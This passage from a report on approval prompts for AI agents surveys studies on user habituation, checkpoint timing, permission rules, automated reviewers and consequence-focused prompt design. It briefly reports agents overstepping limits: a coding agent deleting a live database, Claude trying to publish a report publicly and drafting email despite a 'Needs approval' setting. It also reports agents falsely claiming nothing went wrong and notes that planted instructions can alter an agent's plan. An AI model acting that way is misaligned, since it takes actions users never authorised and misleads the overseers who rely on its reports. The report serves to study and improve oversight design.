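Asking only about the riskiest actions could reduce interruptions without reducing protection. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of which deserve refusal. If it asks about every action and the user blocks 13.6% of the bad ones, they stop 0.68 bad actions on average. Now suppose it asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, which include four of the five bad ones. If the user blocks 17% of those four, the rate Anthropic found early in a session, they again stop 0.68 on average, with 950 fewer interruptions.

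The user would probably do better than that, because 8% of the prompts should now be refused instead of 0.5%. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe, people refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but people plausibly look harder when they expect to find a problem.

Time without prompts may also restore some attention. In Vance and colleagues' app store experiment, the odds that a student would reject a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, though this estimate is imprecise. The breaks didn't make up for the decline over three weeks.

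Asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter, because nobody reviews the bad actions that no longer trigger one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents under different approval policies. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% of the attacks succeeded, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from attacks using actions that the policy allowed without asking. The exact figures, though not the problem itself, depend on an assumed model of how quickly users tire.

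Letting users choose which prompts to remove has a similar risk. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent can do without review. A user who is tired of approving one test script might allow all Python programs, including any that delete their files.

### Changing how prompts look

If people tune out prompts because they look familiar, changing the appearance should help. Researchers call a warning that changes each time polymorphic. Vance and colleagues tested this in their app store by showing some students 16 variations of the warning, half of them animated. These students also rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. After three weeks they still rejected 76%, compared with 55% for students who always saw the same design.

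This is good evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the designs and the students were using their own phones. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), which reports a brain-imaging experiment, also found that warnings that changed kept their advantage throughout a five-day week. But the three-week study was short compared with how long people use an agent, and rejection rates in it still fell by 11 percentage points, so users might eventually get used to the changes too.

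Changing a prompt's appearance also can't make it easier to understand. The students only had to spot one of four plainly worded permissions, but a developer who doesn't know what a command does won't learn it from a red background or a shaking window. Constantly changing prompts could irritate users, who can then turn the prompts off.

It may be better to keep routine prompts plain and make prompts for consequential actions look different. Users can then recognize a consequential action by its prompt, whereas random variation draws as much attention to saving a file as to deleting a database. This only works if the distinctive prompts stay rare, because otherwise users will get used to them too.

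### Making people slow down or think first

A designer can also make approval take more effort. The simplest way is to add clicks, but this doesn't seem to work well. Akhawe and Felt found that browser warnings that took two clicks to bypass didn't have lower click-through rates than those that took one. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Once people have decided to continue, an extra click gives them no new reason to reconsider.

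Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient to replace a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Under the three designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or click a button to see it.

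When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, 64% of participants who saw the suggestion immediately followed it. With the three designs that added friction, this fell to 48%. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people who got no AI advice were right 49% of the time on the same meals. Friction therefore undid only part of the damage from the bad advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no clear reason to prefer a delay over the other two.

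The friction also didn't improve results overall. Counting both correct and incorrect AI suggestions, participants made the best choice 33% of the time with friction and 35% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They presumably lost about as much by ignoring good advice as they gained by ignoring bad advice. This would be a bigger problem for an agent that is almost always right. If five actions in 1,000 should be refused and extra friction makes users wrongly refuse 1% of the others, users will block about ten good actions to stop at most five bad ones.

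Buçinca and colleagues found that participants tended to like a design less if it helped them more. People who gave a design higher ratings for preference and trust did worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% correct to 11% when the AI was wrong, while the improvement among others was too small to distinguish from chance. A design that works well for its developers may therefore do less for users who just want to get the task done.

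Delays also use up the user's time. If that time is worth $60 an hour, a 30-second wait costs $0.50. In the earlier example, a $200 plane ticket has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the wait makes the user 19 percentage points more likely to notice the error, as in the choice of ingredients, it is worth 0.02 × $200 × 0.19 = $0.76, or $0.26 more than it costs. For a $20 purchase, it would be worth less than $0.08. With 100 routine prompts a day, a user would spend 50 minutes waiting, and many users would probably switch to another window until the button became available.

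Asking users to type the name of the target, such as the database to be deleted, should work better than a delay in one respect, because they have to look at what the agent is about to change. They could then notice that the agent has picked the live database instead of the test copy. However, this can't help a user who knows the right name but not what the database contains. A fixed phrase such as "confirm" is weaker because people can learn to type it automatically. There is little direct evidence on typed confirmations, and Buçinca and colleagues didn't test them.

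Mitchell and colleagues propose applying similar ideas to agents, under the name "strategic friction". Users could record their own view before seeing what the agent recommends, or choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. At high-stakes moments, the agent could ask users what assumption their approval rests on. Mitchell and colleagues argue for these designs in a position paper without testing them, and they acknowledge that users may dislike them.

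Recording a view first could be practical when the user has a clear expectation. Before an agent deletes old files, for example, it could ask roughly how many the user expects it to delete. If they answer "about 50" and the agent has selected 3,000, the software can flag the difference, even if the user would have skimmed past the number in an ordinary prompt. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require the user to understand any code.

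Asking users to write a reason demands more of them and is easier to evade. A user who has to explain why they want to delete a customer database may realise that they don't know what else depends on it. But if they have to give reasons ten times a day, they will probably start typing "needed for task" without thinking.

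## Deciding how often to ask during a long task

An agent that works for an hour can ask its user about every step, ask only when it has finished, or do something in between. It can also settle some questions in advance by having the user approve a plan or a rule, or leave routine decisions to an automated reviewer. For example, an agent organising a workshop might compare venues, reserve one, draw up a guest list, email 40 invitations and order lunch. The table shows what its user would decide under each option and what they could still prevent.

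| Option | What the user decides | What they can still stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Whether each action should run | Any action, before it runs | The user stops reading, or spends as long supervising as the task would take by hand |
| Chosen checkpoints | Whether the work so far is right | Everything after the checkpoint | The agent sends the invitations between two checkpoints |
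| End only | Whether to accept the result | Only what hasn't taken effect yet | A wrong date in the first step spoils the later ones |
| Plan approval | Whether the outline makes sense | A bad approach, before work starts | The plan is fine, but the agent reserves the wrong room |
| Session approval | Whether the agent may use a site, folder or tool for now | Anything outside that site, folder or tool | The permission covers more than the user had in mind |
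| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, ask about or forbid | Forbidden actions automatically, "ask" actions one at a time | A rule is too broad, or "ask" only postpones the decision |
| Automated review | The doubtful cases that the reviewer passes on | Those cases only | The reviewer lets through something the user would have refused |

### How people supervise a long task

An agent can ask for confirmation at every step, at checkpoints or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to work out mathematically how often it should ask. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

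Seven of the eight participants were unhappy with checking only at the end. One said the result was so far from what they wanted that the run had been a waste of time. Another would rather have done the task by hand than check everything. Six said they could take over the screen at any moment but were unsure when to look.

When something went wrong, most participants went through the same cycle:

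- **Confirmation:** The user compares the result with what they expected.
- **Diagnosis:** If it looks wrong, they go back to the beginning and look through the steps until they find the first mistake.
- **Correction:** They tell the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

In the travel task, for instance, an agent's log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who checks only at the end has to find that click among all the others, and the agent then has to repeat everything that depended on the date.

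Participants failed to identify a mistake in five of the 40 runs. In three of these, they had noticed an odd result in a cooking game but expected the agent to correct itself later. In two other runs, they fixed the spreadsheet themselves because the errors were minor.

### The formula for expected time

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

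T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j
- P is the chance that the agent got all the steps from i + 1 to j right
- V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step j, with the best choice of later checkpoints
- F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m
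- D(m) is the time the user needs to inspect steps i + 1 to m
- K is the time the user needs to explain the correction
- R(m) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.

The user spends C on every check. If the work is right, they move on to the rest of the task. If it isn't, they find the mistake, explain it and wait for the agent to redo the later steps. They then continue from step m − 1, the last step they know to be right. To find the best schedule, the software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule.

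### A ten-step example

In a ten-step image-editing task with the values Zhou and colleagues used in a longer simulation, the agent gets each step right 91% of the time and needs 10 seconds to redo a step. The user needs 10 seconds to confirm the work and 3 seconds to inspect a step. K can be zero because the user makes about one correction per task on average, whatever the schedule.

The chance that the agent gets all ten steps right is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%. Suppose its first mistake is in step 3. If the user checks only at the end, they inspect three steps (9 seconds) and the agent redoes eight (80 seconds). With a check after step 5, the agent redoes only three steps, which saves 50 seconds. But that check takes 10 seconds even when nothing is wrong.

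Averaging over all the places where mistakes could happen, the formula gives these times for fixed schedules:

| The user confirms after | Checks if nothing goes wrong | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 | 123 seconds |
| Every second step | 5 | 79 seconds |
| Steps 4, 7 and 10 | 3 | 68 seconds |
| Steps 5 and 10 | 2 | 67 seconds |
| Step 10 only | 1 | 87 seconds |

The agent's first run adds 100 seconds to every row. Software that recalculates the schedule after each mistake does slightly better, at 66 seconds.

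Two or three checks are clearly better than one or ten, but their exact position hardly matters here. Zhou and colleagues also found in simulations that their schedules were only slightly faster than randomly placed checkpoints, as long as the random schedule had the right number of checks on average.

The agent's reliability matters far more. In a 16-step version of this task, the model puts a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one at the end if it gets 99% right. Zhou and colleagues took their error rates from agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks. Agents have improved much since then, so saving time is now a weaker reason to interrupt the user.

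### What the user study found

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university, who supervised a simulated agent in an online shop, an image editor and a cooking game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Participants confirmed more often but spent 38% less time on each confirmation, since they only had to think about the latest few steps. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

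The average saving in real use would probably be smaller, because the comparison used runs that contained a mistake. At the error rates in the model, about a third of runs would contain none, and an extra checkpoint would only add time to those. The study also compared the checkpoints with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show how people would have coped with confirming every step.

### What a time-saving schedule leaves out

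The model minimises time and treats every mistake as work the agent can redo, so it does not by itself protect the user from irreversible harm. For example, if the agent sends 40 workshop invitations with the wrong date, it can send corrections but can't undo the original emails.

Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints review work that the agent has already done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

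Adding a check right before a consequential action may take little extra time. Suppose step 8 of the ten-step task sends an email. Checking after steps 4, 7 and 10, instead of after steps 5 and 10, puts a check right before the email and adds less than a second to the expected time. The check after step 7 would have to show both the finished work and the email the agent is about to send.

The model also assumes that users notice every mistake when they check, and that repeated checks don't tire them. Both assumptions are optimistic, given that professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The model can therefore be used to estimate how often to ask an attentive user, but not how often an agent can ask before the user stops paying attention.

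Users can help choose the checkpoints. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long projects to AI, participants wanted a lot of control but few interruptions. The paper proposes that the agent identify likely milestones and ambiguities before starting, then agree with the user on which ones call for a check-in.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes how people use the agent OpenClaw. One user set a single checkpoint, so the agent prepared outreach messages without interruption but sent nothing until a person had approved it. Other users were annoyed when the agent asked again about steps they had already authorised. One of them ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step.

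### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the user reviews an outline of the whole task before the agent starts. This is a good time to correct a misunderstanding, because the agent hasn't acted on it yet. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they seem to engage with the plans, though they may still miss flaws.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could review and change each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they didn't trust a flawed one, depending on the task and group.

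Editing plans didn't reliably help. One flawed plan combined two currency trades into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing that plan raised the share of correct results from zero to only 10% to 13%. Participants also edited plans that were already perfect and made some of them worse. In a task about setting alarms, the share of correct results fell from 92% to 78%. People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

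A good plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it well. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right in 3% to 6% of runs when it worked alone and in 22% to 23% when users reviewed each action. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. The finding that people trust plausible plans probably still holds, since better models also write more plausible plans.

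A plan is more useful if it sets limits that are easy to check. In the older side panel of Claude's browser extension, the plan lists Claude's approach and the websites it will visit. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude needs further approval to use any other site and still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. For the workshop, "use these three venue websites and ask before reserving" would protect the user better than "find a suitable venue".

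### Approving a whole session

Session approval lets the agent repeat a type of action, or work in a certain place, without asking again. In Claude's newer side panel, for example, the user can allow one action or everything on the current website. This suits a task with many similar steps, such as comparing prices on a hotel's site.

The risk of granting permission for a whole site or folder is that it can cover actions the user didn't consider. Someone who allows all actions on a hotel's site so the agent can compare prices may also have allowed it to cancel an existing booking. Anthropic limits this risk by having Claude ask again before it downloads files, enters sensitive information or gives another service access, even on sites the user always allows.

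Permissions also tend to accumulate, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they trace to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during development work.

### Standing rules and postponed decisions

With a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", a user decides in advance about every later action of that kind. In principle, this lets users decide calmly, before the agent is waiting for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do.

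The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks participants had given it. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer forwarded to them. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

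| | Every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but gave weaker protection. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also produced no statistically reliable time savings when the time spent writing them was included.

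The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at the prompt, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less strict. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant's "ask" rule later prompted them about an action to which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24. Yan didn't collect their reasons. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or it may be harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding request than to reject the idea in general.

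Choosing "ask" can still be sensible, because a "never" rule can also block necessary actions. For spending, it would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and the "never" rules that participants did write blocked 11 necessary actions as well as 31 cases of overreach. This doesn't fully explain the choice, because 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, although they couldn't have known that in advance.

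The reason the rules group approved so much more at the prompt is less clear. Participants who forbade a category never saw prompts about it, so the remaining prompts may have gone to more permissive people. That can't explain the whole difference, because the figures for blocked overreach include everyone's actions, whether or not the agent asked. Writing rules may also have made participants feel already protected, but the experiment can't test this.

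The study has other limits. Yan defined overreach by what the tasks required, which may differ from what people wanted. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, and many may have wanted the call. Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes. Over weeks of use, people who have to approve every action would probably become less careful, which could narrow the gap.

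Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random. The software first assigned people at random, but the rules group ended up small, so Yan recruited more participants for that group alone. More than half of its final members joined this way. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the late recruits don't explain the result. But that estimate is less precise because only 16 of those participants wrote rules. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

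Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", which actions will need their approval and how often. To leave users fewer routine cases to judge, the software could also learn narrower rules from their answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow those automatically while still asking about new recipients.

### What automated review leaves for the user

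An automated reviewer can remove nearly all routine prompts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and asks for approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user, without changing the limits. OpenAI reports that sessions with this option stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests.

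The kind of prompt changes too. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without going through the reviewer. The user may not hear about a blocked action, but the session returns to them after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A prompt can then mean that the agent is stuck or that the user has a real choice to make. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user had to decide what to do next.

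The user can no longer stop anything the reviewer allows. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer can therefore skip the prompt when the user's instructions were vague and a question would have helped most.

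Users may still approve bad actions even when a reviewer forwards every doubtful one to them. In Yan's experiment, the reviewer forwarded ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. Removing harmless prompts saved participants effort but didn't make them noticeably stricter about the rest. The session was short, so the experiment may understate how much a lighter load helps over a full working day.

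### What products offer now

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user very often or to rely on automated decisions that the user could barely see or control.

At one end, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. Codex let users switch automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

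Settings didn't always work as labelled. In the Claude chatbot, users could mark a tool as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude still created an email draft without asking when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who picks that setting will reasonably expect a prompt. Users could stop Claude from creating drafts without asking only by blocking the tool.

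Permissions were also hard to withdraw. When a user gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, new sessions started without that access, but the original session still had it when reopened. The researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Many of the 21 were designed to reduce the user's work, for example by predicting the right permissions from the request, but none fully combined low effort with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

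Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from the outside, and the products have changed since. Automated review is now the default in the newer side panel of Claude's browser extension, where Claude no longer presents a plan first. Users can switch to approving each action or turn off approvals. But Anthropic also keeps a short list of actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, including changes to permission settings and permanent deletions, so Claude should still ask before emptying the trash.

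## Writing a prompt that shows the effect of one action

When an agent asks for approval, the user needs to know what will change if they say yes. Many prompts instead show the operation, such as a line of code or a tool name, so the user has to work out what it would do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who asked the Codex agent to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex showed the user a dense line of code and asked whether to run it. The code checked that the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. Its only lasting effect was to change one word, but a user who can't read such code couldn't have distinguished it from a line that emptied the file.

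The 290 reports in that study date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. 31 reports (11%) involved a prompt that showed a command without its effect. Coding tools normally show commands this way, so these are probably only the cases where the omission mattered and somebody noticed.

### What a good prompt contains

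Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send Dana the March receipts." Dana is the user's accountant. The agent finds a folder of receipts in the user's cloud storage and asks:

> Allow **share_folder** on "Receipts 2026"?
>
> [Cancel] [OK]

This is accurate, but the user can't tell from it who will get access, or to what.

A better prompt starts with the user's original instruction, word for word. Hossain and colleagues recommend this so that users compare the action with what they asked for rather than with their memory of it. Quoting the instruction matters most when it contains a limit, such as "March". The software should copy the instruction from the conversation rather than have the agent summarize it, because an agent that has overlooked the limit may also leave it out of the summary.

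The prompt then shows the exact target and values, in the form the software will use. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the whole directory. A prompt with the full location would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake. "The usual account" and "Alex" are also ambiguous if the user has two accounts or knows two people called Alex.

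The prompt should then describe the resulting change, ideally as a before and after. For a shared folder, it should show who has access now and who will have access afterwards. For an email, it should show the full text, since that is what the recipient will read. A verdict such as "safe" is less useful. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether deleting all the temporary files in a project is safe without knowing the project and how its owner works. The user often has this information when the software lacks it.

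An action may also affect people other than the user. One of Cloudscape's sample prompts asks for permission to delete three databases and warns that other services still use two of them. Naming those services would improve the prompt further, because the user could then check with the people who run them. Before an agent cancels a meeting, the prompt should list who will receive the cancellation.

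The user also needs to know whether they can undo the action, how, and for how long. "This can be undone" is too vague if undoing it takes a phone call or works only until midnight.

Finally, the prompt should state whether the agent will skip the step, stop altogether or look for another way if the user refuses. Otherwise, someone who thinks that refusing will ruin an hour of work may approve a step they dislike. Cloudscape advises that the agent acknowledge a refusal in the conversation. If the user never answers, the request should expire and the agent should report that nothing ran.

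The agent also needs to understand the refusal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design in which a second AI model reviews commands. When a command is refused, the agent receives the reason, along with instructions to choose a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in another form. Refusals by people should work the same way. Otherwise, an agent that may not delete a file with one command could try a different command.

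With all of this included, the prompt about the receipts could look like this:

> **Let anyone with the link open "Receipts 2026"?**
>
> **You asked:** "Send Dana the March receipts."
>
> **Folder:** "Receipts 2026" in your cloud storage, with receipts from January to November.
>
> **Change:** Only you can open this folder now. Anyone with the link will be able to view and download everything in it.
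>
> **Other people:** Dana will receive the link and could pass it on.
>
> **Undo:** You can switch off the link at any time, but you can't take back copies that people have downloaded.
>
> **If you refuse:** The folder stays private, and the agent will ask how else to send the receipts.
>
> [Keep private] [Change what to share] [Create public link]

The user can now see that the folder covers eleven months instead of one, and that the link would work for anyone, not just Dana. The software can display both facts without recognising either as a mistake.

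The title states the most important effect because some people will read nothing else. A prompt for renaming a file needs only the old and new names, so one this long would be excessive.

### Buttons, defaults and edits

Buttons labeled "Keep private" and "Create public link" are clear even to users who skip the text above, unlike "OK" and "Cancel". Those labels are particularly confusing when the action is itself a cancellation, since a user who sees "Cancel the meeting?" can't be sure what the "Cancel" button will do. Cloudscape keeps general labels such as "Allow" and puts the details in the title, which also works as long as people read the title.

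For risky actions, Cloudscape advises against selecting the approve button in advance, because a user could confirm the action by pressing Enter accidentally. This could easily happen, since an agent's prompt can appear while the user is typing something else. Selecting the refuse button would be safer, but an accidental key press could then block an action the user wanted. Cloudscape avoids both problems in its prompts for single decisions by selecting neither button.

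A button that approves one action shouldn't also approve future ones. In the Codex example, one option was to run the code and never ask again about the command "sed -i", which edits files directly. By choosing it, a user who only wanted to change one word could have allowed the agent to edit other files without asking.

An edit option is useful when an action is almost right. The user in the example could limit the link to the March receipts instead of refusing and explaining the problem. But an edit can change the effect in ways the user doesn't expect. If they correct a recipient's address and the new one belongs to someone outside the company, that person would receive a confidential attachment. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking an action again if its details change after the review. The software should therefore work out the effects of the edited action and show them before running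 it. It should also tell the agent what the user changed, or the agent may later tell Dana in a message that she has the whole year's receipts.

### Testing a prompt built around consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. The two fullest prompts in their study contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged.

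The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, with 20 for each of four prompts. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied six harmless and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and some followed as many as 12 earlier steps.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. Another prompt added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The full log also included the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done so far, in chronological order. The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the effect of the action.

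In the earlier invoice example, the agent asks to send an auditor raw rows instead of summary totals. The exact details wouldn't make the problem clear, because the user would have to find the log line about the raw rows and connect it to the attachment.

The consequence prompt quotes the user's restriction and then, right above the buttons, shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It also highlights the two earlier steps that support this statement, which the user can open. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

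| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were organised around the consequence.

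That last gain is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals with the consequence prompt than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The gain in comprehension is also uncertain, at 5.1 points with an interval from -4.1 to 14.8. The evidence that people decided faster is a little stronger, with an estimated difference of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

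Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the larger drop between the plain prompt and the log. An interval about as wide as the one for the last step would not come close to zero, so the extra information probably did help. Part of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to refuse, since approvals of harmless requests also fell.

The consequence prompt made no difference to violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the prompt and the same number with the log. In the invoice example, the raw rows went straight into the file the agent wanted to send, but if data pass through several files first, one sentence may be too short to explain how they got there. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for these cases, but they haven't tested either. Task length alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle.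 In 12-step tasks, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the consequence prompt and 20 of 60 with the log, though these groups are too small to settle the question.

The consequence prompt took 17 seconds longer to read than the plain one, which costs about $0.28 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. But it helped people refuse 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. For a non-refundable $200 ticket with a 2% chance of being wrong, this would be worth 0.02 × $200 × 0.31 = $1.24. For a $20 purchase it would be worth only $0.12, so a plain prompt would be the better choice. This assumes that people would improve as much when unsafe requests are rare, which the study can't show.

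*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) found a similar benefit in cryptocurrency wallets, which ask users to "sign" requests from websites and often show little more than raw data. Some participants used a simulated wallet that also explained each request in plain language, such as which website could spend how much of their money. With these explanations, 9.8% of participants approved a request for unlimited access to their funds, compared with 36.5% without them, and 17.7% approved a phishing request, compared with 32.7%.

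People also became more willing to approve harmless requests, which did not happen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Approvals of an ordinary login, for example, rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so clear information can evidently reassure people as well as warn them.

However, the new wallet also labelled each request as low, medium or high risk, with matching colours, and participants mentioned these labels more often than anything else. Some may have followed the label without understanding the request. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 64 people in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and its text and tables give different figures for how much longer people took with the new wallet. The study supports plain-language explanations, but it can't show how much they help without the risk labels.

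### Where the details should come from

An agent could write its own prompt, but it may describe the action incorrectly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, lists inaccurate self-reporting among the ways agents fail. In the study of file damage, one agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account.

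These reports mostly concern what agents claimed after acting, but a description written before the action has the same weakness. If the agent misunderstands what a command does, its description will repeat the misunderstanding. Instructions planted by an attacker can change the agent's description of its plan as well as the plan itself.

The software should fill in the prompt's target and values from the saved tool call that it will run. The agent's explanation is still useful because only the agent can provide its reason for the action. The prompt can include this explanation under a separate label, such as "The agent's reason".

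European payment law contains a precedent for this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for the codes that people use to authorise electronic payments. When these rules apply, the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. The Commission justified linking the code to the payment by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

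An agent's prompts can work the same way. If a user approves a $50 ticket and the price rises to $80, the approval should lapse and the agent should have to ask again. Approval sometimes needs to depend on more than the amount and payee. An airline could receive the right amount for a flight on the wrong day, so approval for a ticket should also depend on the flight and the date.

The law firm Ashurst states that EU and UK payer authentication requirements apply when an AI agent initiates a payment on the payer's behalf. The EU is replacing the wider payment law, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's final vote is planned for 14 December 2026 and that most provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

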